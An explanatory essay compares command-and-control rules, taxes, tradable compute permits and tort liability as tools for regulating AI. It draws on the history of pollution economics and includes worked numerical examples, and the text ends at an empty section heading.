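# Command-and-control or market-based regulation for AI

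## Why pollution economists favoured taxes and permits over prescriptive rules

Governments can use command-and-control or market-based regulation to reduce the harm that businesses do to people outside them. Under command-and-control, the law requires a firm to use a given practice, meet a given standard or obtain approval, with penalties for breach. Under market-based regulation, the government makes the harm costly to the firm and lets it choose how to reduce it. Economists developed most of the case for market-based regulation in the 1960s and 1970s to address air and water pollution. Governments now face the same choice for artificial intelligence (AI). Proposals include taxes on computing power, tradable permits for training or running models, liability for harm, and rules that developers must meet before they train or release a model.

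Both kinds of regulation respond to an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside it and isn't reflected in its price. A coal-fired power station pays for its coal and workers but not for the illness its smoke causes downwind, so its electricity sells for less than its full cost to society, and people buy more of it than they would if the price covered that cost.

Governments have mostly regulated pollution with prescriptive rules, an approach called command-and-control. A technology standard requires specific equipment, such as a scrubber to remove sulphur from a power station's chimney gas. A performance standard sets a limit, such as the amount of sulphur emitted per unit of fuel, and lets the plant decide how to meet it. The alternative is an incentive instrument, which puts a price on harm and lets firms decide how to respond. The main ones for pollution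 are the Pigouvian tax, equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, and tradable permits (or cap-and-trade), a fixed total of allowances that firms may buy and sell.

Nearly all pollution regulation before 1990 was prescriptive, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), a history of the American market in sulphur dioxide. Schmalensee and Stavins make the standard complaint that a uniform requirement imposes the same clean-up on plants that differ in age, technology and fuel, even though the cost may vary widely among them.

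### From a tax on harm to a price for a chosen target

In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. Factory smoke makes the two differ, because the town pays for damaged buildings, extra laundry and more artificial light, and none of this appears in the factory's accounts. A better contract cannot fix the problem, because the victims have no contract with the factory. Pigou wanted the state to correct the difference by taxing harmful activities and paying "bounties" (subsidies) for beneficial ones. Britain already had a similar tax in its petrol duty, which funded the roads that motor cars wore out. But Pigou did not think prices could solve every problem. He wanted an authority with the power to limit building heights and densities in towns, where each building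 affects many others.

The exact formula, a tax equal to the harm done by the last unit of pollution, owes much to economists after Pigou. *A History of Pricing Pollution* (Banzhaf, 2020) disputes the usual story that modern pollution pricing simply applies Pigou's ideas, pointing to a thirty-year gap in the discussion, among other things.

Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that harm is reciprocal: stopping a factory's smoke hurts the factory and its customers, just as the smoke hurts the neighbours. He therefore objected to economists asking how to restrain the party that causes the harm. The aim, he argued, should be to avoid the more serious harm, and the parties can sometimes work out how to do this themselves. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer does $3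 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, keeping the third steer costs an extra $3. If it does not, the farmer would offer up to $3 to be rid of the steer, and the rancher gives up that $3 by keeping it. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 on top of its other costs, so the law determines who pays but does not change the size of the herd.

This works only when bargaining costs nothing, as Coase said. People have to find each other, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side complies. When these transaction costs are high, the initial legal rights matter a great deal. Coase thought government regulation was especially likely to help with smoke, which involves many people. In their survey of the field, *Environmental Economics*, Cropper and Oates (1992) took that as a reason to set private bargaining aside for most air and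 water pollution.

Coase's second argument is a stronger objection to the tax. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of harm a year, a filter costs $90, and the neighbours could avoid the harm by moving, at a cost of $40. A tax of $100 makes the factory buy the filter, so society spends $90 on a problem it could have solved for $40. Coase conceded that a tax could avoid this if the government based it on the loss that the smoke causes once everyone has responded in the best way. But the government would need detailed knowledge of individual preferences, and Coase could not see how anyone would gather it.

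By this point the debate is about information, and the next two contributions both try to require less of it. John Dales, an economist at the University of Toronto who worked on pollution in the Great Lakes, proposed a market in pollution rights in 1968. Tom Tietenberg quotes the plan at length in his *Editor's Introduction* to a collection of papers on emissions trading. The government decides how many tons of waste may enter a body of water each year, issues that many rights, and requires every discharger to hold one right per ton. Because there are fewer rights than tons of current waste, the rights have a price. Firms that cut back have rights to sell, firms that expand must buy, and a clean-water group could buy rights and leave them unused. Dales also noticed that ordinary pollution limits already gave firms a valuable right to emit, but firms could not sell it.

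William Baumol and Wallace Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, started from the tax and reached nearly the same conclusion. They thought the harm from one more unit of pollution was usually impossible to measure, since it includes illness and ugliness spread over huge numbers of people. Measuring today's harm would not be enough anyway, because the government would have to set the tax by estimating the damage that would remain after sensible adjustments that had not yet been made. If a factory now does 50 cents of damage per unit of output, but would do only 20 cents after those adjustments, the correct tax is 20 cents.

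Baumol and Oates gave up on the ideal tax. In their scheme, the government picks an admittedly somewhat arbitrary target for air or water quality and charges every polluter the same amount per unit of emissions. If pollution stays above the target, the government raises the charge. Berta (2020), in *Efficiency Without Optimality*, a history of this proposal and Dales's proposal for tradable permits, finds that the two arose separately but for the same reasons. Dales, like Baumol and Oates, treated the acceptable level of pollution as a political decision and confined economics to how to reach it cheaply.

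This is a big retreat from Pigou, and its drawback is that the method can meet a bad target at low cost. Baumol and Oates accepted this, and recommended their method only where the evidence shows that an activity does serious harm and that cutting it is not hugely expensive.

### Why one price gives the cheapest cuts

The argument rests on marginal abatement cost, the cost to a firm of cutting one more unit of the harmful activity. In a simple example, two firms, A and B, each emit 20 units, and the government wants to cut the total by 20. A's marginal abatement cost is 2*a* dollars, where *a* is the number of units it has already cut, and B's is 6*b*. Each further cut costs a firm more than the last, and B's marginal cost is three times A's when both have cut the same amount. Adding up the marginal costs gives total costs of *a*² for A and 3*b*² for B.

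A performance standard that makes each firm cut 10 units costs A $100 and B $300, or $400 in all. But the tenth unit costs A about $20 and B about $60, so if A cut one more unit and B one fewer, the air would be just as clean and the total cost would be lower. Shifting cuts from B to A keeps saving money until both firms have the same marginal cost, $30, which happens when A cuts 15 units and B cuts 5. A's cuts then cost $225 and B's cost $75, for a total of $300, a quarter less than under the standard.

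A government that knew both cost curves could order A to cut 15 and B to cut 5. Usually it does not know them, and firms have a strong incentive to exaggerate their costs. A tax works without that knowledge, because each firm cuts for as long as cutting is cheaper than paying the tax. A tax of $30 leads A to cut 15 and B to cut 5. If the government had first guessed $24, the firms would have cut only 12 and 4, and it would have seen the shortfall and raised the rate. Baumol and Oates proved the general result for any number of plants. Their proof assumes that firms minimise the cost of whatever they produce and take the tax rate and input prices as given, but not that they maximise profit.

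Tradable permits produce the same result as a tax. Suppose the government gives firms A and B 10 permits each. A can cut five extra units of pollution for $20 to $30 each, and B would pay $30 to $60 each to avoid cutting five units. At a price of $30 per permit, A sells five permits to B for $150.

| | Equal cuts of 10 | Tax of $30 | 10 free permits each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units cut (A, B) | 10, 10 | 15, 5 | 15, 5 |
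| Cost of the cuts | $400 | $300 | $300 |
| A's total bill | $100 | $375 | $75 |
| B's total bill | $300 | $525 | $225 |

Both firms do better with free permits than under equal cuts. Under the tax both do much worse, because they also pay $600 on the 20 units they still emit. The government can spend that money or use it to reduce other taxes, so it is not lost to society, but the payment largely explains which instruments industries accept. Most working permit schemes have given out permits free on the basis of past emissions, as Tietenberg reports, and the reason is mainly political. In an auction, the firms would have paid about as much as under the tax.

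The remaining difference is that permits fix the quantity of pollution and let the market set the price, while a tax fixes the price and the government has to wait to see the quantity. Dales thought repeated tax changes would be costly to administer, but Baumol and Oates expected officials to learn the right rate quickly. Martin Weitzman's 1974 rule for choosing between taxes and permits depends on whether an error in the price or in the quantity would do more damage.

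### What the result needs

The example makes several unstated assumptions, the first of which is that an inspector can count units of pollution. Cropper and Oates stress that the tax must fall on the emissions themselves. A firm taxed on its output, or on an input such as fuel, gains nothing by producing the same output or burning the same fuel more cleanly. Where nobody can monitor emissions, a tax on a closely related input may be the best available, but it is a weaker instrument. Measuring water pollution is difficult because an ideal charge would cover many properties of the waste. *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* (Oates and Baumol, 1975) lists the oxygen it uses up, its various lasting poisons, its temperature and its volume. Daniel Cole and Peter Grossman later cited the cost of monitoring as part of their case for prescriptive rules.

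Each unit of pollution must also do the same harm whoever emits it. This is true of carbon dioxide, which warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, but not of most local pollution. Suppose A sits in open country, where a unit does $10 of harm, and B sits beside a city, where it does $40. Under equal cuts, the remaining emissions do $500 of harm. After the trade, A emits 5 units and B emits 15, and the harm rises to $650. The trade saves the firms $100 but does their neighbours $150 more harm. In principle, regulators could fix this with permits that allow fewer emissions where each unit does more harm. Tietenberg notes that such systems are complex to run, which is why regulators looked for simpler substitutes.

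Costs also have to differ between firms. If A and B had identical cost curves, equal cuts would already be the cheapest, so a tax or permit market would not make the cuts cheaper. Someone also has to enforce the scheme, because a firm that can emit without paying the tax or holding a permit has no reason to cut.

Even when these conditions hold, a price is a poor way to control some harms. Oates and Baumol saw a strong case for prohibiting pollutants that build up over time, such as mercury and the pesticide DDT, because a charge that only reduces the flow leaves the stock growing. They also worried about thresholds. A river can absorb waste up to a point and then lose all its oxygen, and the safe amount depends on the weather, but a tax schedule cannot be adjusted every week to match. The two economists conceded these limits even though they had proved the least-cost theorem, and the limits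 matter for any harm that is sudden or hard to reverse.

### What happened when governments tried it

*Economic Prescriptions for Environmental Problems* (Hahn, 1989) cites a review of simulations which found that permits could cut the cost of pollution control by more than 90% in some cases, then examines how real schemes performed. On the Fox River in Wisconsin, analysts had expected trading between paper mills and sewage plants to save about $7 million a year, but only one trade took place in six years. The rules split the river into clusters of six or seven firms, permits lasted only five years, and buyers had to show that they "needed" the permits. Trades that only lowered operating costs were not allowed, even though lowering costs is the main purpose of permit trading.

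The federal emissions trading programme for air pollution, which began in 1974, did better. It saved firms billions of dollars but made little or no difference to total emissions. Almost all the savings came from adjustments within individual firms, because trades between firms involved so much paperwork and legal doubt. From 1982 to 1987, refiners could trade credits while the government reduced the lead in gasoline. Hahn thought this scheme, which applied the same terms to old and new refineries, was the closest to the textbook.

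The sulphur dioxide market was a much larger test. Congress created it in 1990 to curb acid rain. It covered the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units from 1995, and from 2000 it capped emissions from about 3,200 units at 8.95 million tons a year, around half the 1980 level. Plants received free allowances, which they could sell or save for later. Continuous monitors measured their emissions, and a plant without enough allowances owed $2,000 for each excess ton. Compliance was almost complete. Schmalensee and Stavins report that power-plant emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while generation from coal rose by 25%. By 2010 emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons.

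The fall in emissions shows that the cap worked, but not that trading was better than a rule, since a strict enough rule with the same monitors could also have cut emissions. The comparison between them depends on cost. Schmalensee and Stavins put the saving from trading at between 15% and 90%, and much of that range comes from the choice of prescriptive rule to compare with. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheap to ship east, and many plants cut emissions by switching to it. A performance standard would also have let plants switch, so trading had less of an advantage over that standard than over a rule forcing every plant to buy a scrubber. The market also missed some savings, since marginal abatement costs still differed a good deal between plants in the first two years, as Carlson and colleagues found in 2000.

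The location problem is harder to dismiss than the programme's reputation suggests. Schmalensee and Stavins say that trading produced no significant "hot spots", meaning places with unacceptably high concentrations. But trading can raise the total damage to health without creating a hot spot, if it moves emissions from thinly populated areas to places upwind of large cities. Every ton counted the same in the market, wherever it was emitted, and Schmalensee and Stavins cite work suggesting that trading tons at rates based on the damage they cause could have done better.

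The choice of target mattered more than any of this. Estimates put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which was not why Congress had acted, and the gains to lakes and forests were small. With benefits so far above costs, a tighter cap would very probably have been worthwhile. Regulators could see from the allowance price how cheap further cuts were, but the law did not let them lower the cap in response. Court decisions and new regulations later caused the market to virtually collapse.

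The European Union adopted its own market, for carbon dioxide, in 2003 and opened it in 2005. Carbon dioxide meets the equal-harm condition, so the difficulties lay in the cap. Governments issued more allowances for 2005 to 2007 than firms needed, firms could not carry them into the next period, and the price fell almost to zero. The recession after 2008 produced another surplus, and allowances traded below €10 a ton for much of the 2010s. The EU then tightened the cap and, from 2019, moved surplus allowances into a reserve. By early 2023 the price was near €100. Emissions from the plants covered have fallen substantially since 2005, but part of that fall is due to the recession and to subsidies for wind and solar power. Measuring the effect of the carbon price therefore requires comparing the plants' emissions with what they would have emitted without it.

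## Taxes and tradable permits on computing power

Nobody can directly measure the risk that an AI model creates, the way a regulator can measure carbon dioxide at a chimney. Most proposals to price AI therefore put the price on something easier to count, usually compute, the operations used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Other proposals would tax data centres' electricity use, or tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write and that providers already bill for.

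The right thing to tax depends on what the tax is for. A tax might make data centres pay for the costs they impose locally, replace revenue that governments lose as AI takes over paid work, or reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the rate has to match the harm only when the tax is meant to change behaviour. A tax meant to raise money can fall on profits or sales instead.

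### Three purposes for a tax

The easiest harm to price is the burden on a data centre's neighbours. Data centres need power lines, generating capacity and clean water, and utilities may spread the cost over all their customers. Utilities already meter electricity and water, so a government can tax both without deciding what counts as AI. It must still choose the tax base carefully, because a tax per kilowatt-hour encourages a company to use less power, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages it to forecast its needs accurately. Forecasts matter because households may have to pay for capacity that nobody uses. Ohio addresses this without a tax by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

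Faivre and Cen compare three bases for a tax on data-centre costs, each with its own gap:

| Tax base | What it covers | How firms could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold to users | Use of finished models, but not most training | Run models in-house |
| Purchases of data-centre compute | Training and use | Build their own data centres |
| Electricity and water at data centres | All training and use on the site | Move the computing to another state or country |

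Replacing lost revenue is a different job. Governments raise much of their money from wages, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital owners' share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable wages shrink as the tax increases. If ε is 0.5 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP to 18%.

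Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which providers would pay as a percentage of the price of the tokens they sell. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the model. Since providers could misreport how many tokens they sell, the cloud companies that run the models would check the counts. Tokens are an awkward unit because the same sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens in different models and languages.

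Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt sales to businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. The exemption undercuts another of their aims, to stop the tax system from favouring machines over employees. A company that replaced its accounts department with AI would pay no token tax, because it would be a business customer.

Catastrophic risk, such as losing control of AI systems or someone using them to make biological weapons, is much harder to price. If a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the Pigouvian tax on it would be $100 million. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the tax would be $10 billion, and nobody has the data to tell these cases apart. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the unusually high profits of large developers instead. That would raise money but give developers no reason to be careful, because a careful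 developer and a careless one with equal profits would pay the same.

A data tax could also target large general-purpose models. One version would be proportional to the bytes of training data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. If a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text owed $1 billion, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents. But the compute needed to train a standard language model is also roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this tax would be close to a compute tax.

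### What governments have enacted

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, covers ideas for taxing data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation. The enacted tax that Faivre and Cen cite is Virginia's tax on the electricity that data centres consume. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, describes it as the first such statewide tax in the United States. Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, reported that the agreement on the tax capped it and preserved the industry's existing tax breaks.

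The federal versions are still proposals, ranging from token taxes to an excise tax on data-centre energy, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that one bill would tax tokens to pay for work in areas such as housing construction and child care if AI causes mass unemployment. Another, Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, would put a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. Leahey (2026) highlighted this odd choice. Kilobytes measure the amount of data, not the work a computer does on it, and a program could process the same 10 kilobytes once or a million times.

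Taxes have a political advantage in the United States. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass tax changes with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen think this makes an AI tax more viable than many other federal AI rules. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions out of reconciliation if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a compute tax could probably pass this way, but a duty to test models for safety probably could not.

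### Objections to taxing compute

Critics have mostly attacked taxes meant to slow automation or replace revenue from wages. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that such a tax would make AI more expensive and so slow productivity growth. It also doubts that there is a revenue problem. By its calculation, labour's share of income would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell, whereas the share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. That record is weak evidence about a technology that might do most kinds of work, but it is a fair objection to imposing the tax before wages have started to fall.

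ITIF does not discuss catastrophic risk, but its point about relocation applies even more strongly to such risk. A tax on factory smoke gives a town cleaner air even if the factory moves away, but a country that taxes dangerous training runs gains much less if developers move them abroad, because the finished model could do harm anywhere.

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht distinguishes taxes on hardware from taxes on tokens and argues mainly against taxing hardware. A well-known result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees holds that governments should not tax the goods that firms use to make other goods. A tax on AI chips would raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and everything else that uses them. Albrecht objects less to a token tax that exempts businesses, which amounts to an ordinary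 sales tax. He also suggests that compute may deserve a subsidy, because firms learn from each other's AI work without paying for the benefit.

The Diamond–Mirrlees result concerns how to raise revenue, so it is no reason to leave a harm untaxed. A government can separately subsidise the benefits to other firms. Suppose two training runs each produce $30 million of useful knowledge for others, but one carries $50 million of expected harm and the other $5 million. With a tax on the harm and a subsidy for the knowledge, the dangerous run faces a net charge of $20 million and the safer one receives $25 million. This requires a tax based on each run's expected harm, whereas a flat rate per FLOP depends only on how much computing power the run uses.

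### Permits weighted by risk

A flat compute tax gives a firm no reason to use compute more safely, just as a fuel tax gives it no reason to burn fuel more cleanly. It could even discourage caution, because safety testing uses compute too. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph proposes tradable permits meant to solve this.

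The regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using a compute threshold and other signs of capability. It then caps the total compute available for those runs over a given period and issues permits in units of compute. Independent evaluators examine each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings determine how many permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Developers can trade permits, and those found in random audits to hold too few face escalating penalties.

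Suppose two developers each plan a run of 40 units. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs 20 permits. The other has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 60. If permits cost $1 million each, the second developer would gain by spending up to $40 million on safeguards that earned it the lower multiplier. Audits must be backed by large penalties. If the chance of an audit is one in ten, the penalty for a missing permit has to be more than ten times the permit's price.

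The multiplier also means that the cap limits risk-weighted compute rather than total compute. With 100 permits in total, developers with a multiplier of 0.5 could use 200 units of compute, while developers with a multiplier of 1.5 could use only 67. The cap controls total risk only if the multipliers are accurate. Christoph recommends compute because regulators can verify it without making subjective judgements about a model's capabilities, but setting the multiplier requires those judgements.

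Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to work alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses. Developers might split up their training runs to stay below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on private companies. Christoph still concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. That is true if firms respond by making their models safer, but not if they mainly move work into runs that the regulator does not count.

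### Permits for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to cut the energy that AI uses and help smaller companies compete, so they propose tradable permits for running models. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would damage research. They estimate that OpenAI uses roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs a year just to answer its users' prompts.

In their model, a firm chooses how much compute, *x*, to use. More compute improves performance, and the remaining loss from imperfect performance is *x* to the power −*k*, where *k* sets how quickly extra compute helps. Each unit costs *a* for electricity, cooling and so on. The firm does best by using

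x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now give the firm a fixed number of free permits that it can trade at price *b*. Each unit it uses is a unit it cannot sell, or has to buy, so the cost per unit rises to *a* + *b* and the best choice becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, the firm cuts its compute from 10 units to 7.07. A tax of *b* per unit has the same effect, because it also raises the cost of each unit to *a* + *b*. As with pollution, free permits reduce the firm's bill but don't change how much compute it uses.

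That result holds only if the free allowance is fixed, but under Bornstein and Bedi's own rule it varies with the firm's compute. To avoid driving companies abroad, they would give each firm an allowance equal to its own compute, times a benchmark for power used per FLOP, times an adjustment factor that is normally 1. They do not work out how this changes the incentive, but it follows from their equations. If a firm earns *g* extra units of allowance for each unit it uses, one more unit costs it only *a* + *b*(1 − *g*).

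| Allowance earned per unit used (*g*) | Cost of one more unit | Compute the firm uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed allowance) | 0.020 | 7.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 9.53 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 10.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.008 | 11.18 |

A firm exactly at the benchmark receives as many allowances as it uses, so it has no reason to use less compute. A firm that needs a sixth less power than the benchmark has a *g* of 1.2, and it would use more compute than it would without the scheme. The scheme also has no fixed cap, because the total number of allowances grows whenever firms use more compute. It still rewards firms for using less power per FLOP, so in practice it would be an efficiency standard with trading. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's use of a two-year average of output, but this would only delay the reward for using more compute. Allowances based on what each firm used before the scheme began would restore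 the incentive to use less.

### When a cap beats a tax

A tax and a fixed cap have the same effect when the government knows what cuts will cost. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares them when it has to choose before finding out. The expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

Δ = σ²(C − B) / (2C²)

*C* is the slope of marginal abatement cost, or how quickly each further cut gets more expensive. *B* is how quickly the benefit of each further cut declines, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about costs. When *B* is larger than *C*, Δ is negative and the cap is better.

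Suppose marginal costs are equally likely to be $12 higher or $12 lower than expected, so σ² is 144. If *C* is 2 and *B* is 6, Δ is −72, so the cap is better by $72 on average. Under a tax, a $12 error makes firms cut six units more or fewer than planned, which does a lot of harm when benefits are steep. If *C* is 6 and *B* is 2, the tax is better by $8.

The case for a cap seems especially strong when harm jumps at a threshold. If total compute of up to 100 units is safe and anything more causes a disaster, a tax set slightly too low would let firms pass 100, while a cap at 100 would prevent that. The reasoning behind Weitzman's formula applies here, although the formula itself assumes smooth curves and so does not strictly cover a jump.

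The argument depends on knowing where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, each unit cut within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit of each cut is then constant, so *B* is zero and the tax is better under the formula. A government that wanted to rule out disaster could still cap compute at 50 units, but it would give up a lot of compute that was probably safe.

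### Compute as a measure of risk

All of these schemes work better the more closely compute tracks harm. Carbon dioxide is a good base for a tax partly because its harm adds up, so ten similar power stations do about ten times the damage of one. AI risk may not add up this way. The first firm to build a model that can help design a new pathogen creates a new danger, and a tenth firm that trains a similar model may add little to it, yet a flat tax would charge both the same. Later firms would still add to the danger if their safeguards were worse or if they published their models for anyone to run.

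A regulator could tax only models near or beyond the current frontier, at a rate that rises the further a model exceeds it. The main advantage of a tax is that when there are many firms and the regulator does not know their costs, the firms that can cut their computing use most cheaply will cut the most. But very few firms can train frontier models, so the regulator could examine each one instead.

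Compute also becomes a worse measure of capability over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. If the tax per operation stayed constant, the tax on a model of the same capability would fall by five-sixths each year, and a fixed cap would allow six times as many such models.

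This has already affected thresholds. A permit scheme that began at 10²⁶ operations would not have covered some of the leading models of 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. "Most" means that the largest models may have used more, as a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

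*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, it will cancel out that tenfold reduction from 10²⁶ in about 15 months. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, Anthropic would pay less compute tax than a competitor for an equally capable model, for reasons unrelated to safety.

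Regulators could use a measure other than computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a personal post on X by Tenobrus, who works at the AI evaluator METR. Tenobrus was unsure that pretraining loss is exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, since much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. However, pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan warns that limits based on loss would push developers to do more of their training in that later stage.

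## Liability for harm as an incentive for AI developers

To use taxes or permits, a government must measure risk before any harm occurs. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, is assessed afterward. When an AI model injures someone, a court works out the loss and orders whoever is responsible to pay. In the United States and other common-law countries, such cases fall mostly under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

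Liability puts a price on risk for a developer that expects to pay damages, without an official having to set a rate. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, the expected damages are $5 million, and a precaution that halves the chance is worth up to $2.5 million to the developer. This incentive works only if the developer expects victims to sue and win, and has enough money to pay them.

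### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays even if it was careful.

Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Standard tests cost $4 million and cut the chance to 1%. A new monitoring method costs another $3 million and cuts it to 0.5%. If courts regard the standard tests as reasonable care, a negligence rule gives the developer no reason to buy the new method, because it owes nothing once it has run the tests. Under strict liability, the developer owes damages for any harm the release causes, so the method is worth buying because it reduces expected damages by $5 million.

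Strict liability also affects whether the developer releases the model. Even with both precautions, expected damages are $5 million, so the developer would lose $2 million on average and should not release it. Under a negligence rule, it would make $6 million and release the model.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, expects courts to apply negligence narrowly to AI developers. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. He thinks they will similarly consider whether a developer used established safety techniques, without asking if it should have built that kind of system.

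In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) disputes this. Courts can treat the decision to release a product as careless in itself. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. If juries do judge the decision to release a model in itself, the two rules differ less than in the example.

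Ramakrishnan's better argument for negligence is that strict liability ignores benefits to outsiders. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it may help defenders more, and a court applying negligence can take that into account. Weil would subsidize such benefits and still make developers pay for the harm. Adding subsidies works in principle, as it does with a compute tax, but only if the government pays them and directs them to the right projects.

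### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out the standard way to choose between liability and safety rules. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when firms know more than regulators, because it lets the firms choose their precautions. Frontier developers know more about their models than any agency does. But liability can also discourage them from learning more. Ramakrishnan notes that when a company investigates a danger, it creates evidence that it knew about it, which can expose the company to punitive damages (awards above the victim's loss). Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive, but it matters more in AI because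 society relies on developers to discover the risks.

A bigger problem is that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe, and it has little financial reason to prevent losses that it would never pay for. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose between three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The table shows what each programme would cost the developer under strict liability, where a catastrophe would take all its assets but no more.

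| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

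The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better because a developer can escape liability by taking more care. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing, which is less than $60 million. But no rule that only awards damages could make the comprehensive programme worth $200 million to a firm that expects to lose only $100 million if it does nothing.

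Developers may also avoid being sued. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI model may never learn that AI was involved. Responsibility is also harder to prove when several companies have trained, adapted and deployed the model. Liability can even encourage developers to release a model in a riskier way, by publishing it for anyone to download. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs can show who used it for an attack. There may be no such record for a downloaded model, and victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used.

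Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check every firm. The saving is small when only a few firms train frontier models. Strict liability also spares courts the technical question of what counts as reasonable care, though they still have to decide what caused the harm.

Shavell concluded that activities with major hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. The paper's reasons were that regulators lack knowledge and firms may escape paying for harm they cause, and both problems also apply to catastrophic AI risk.

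### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

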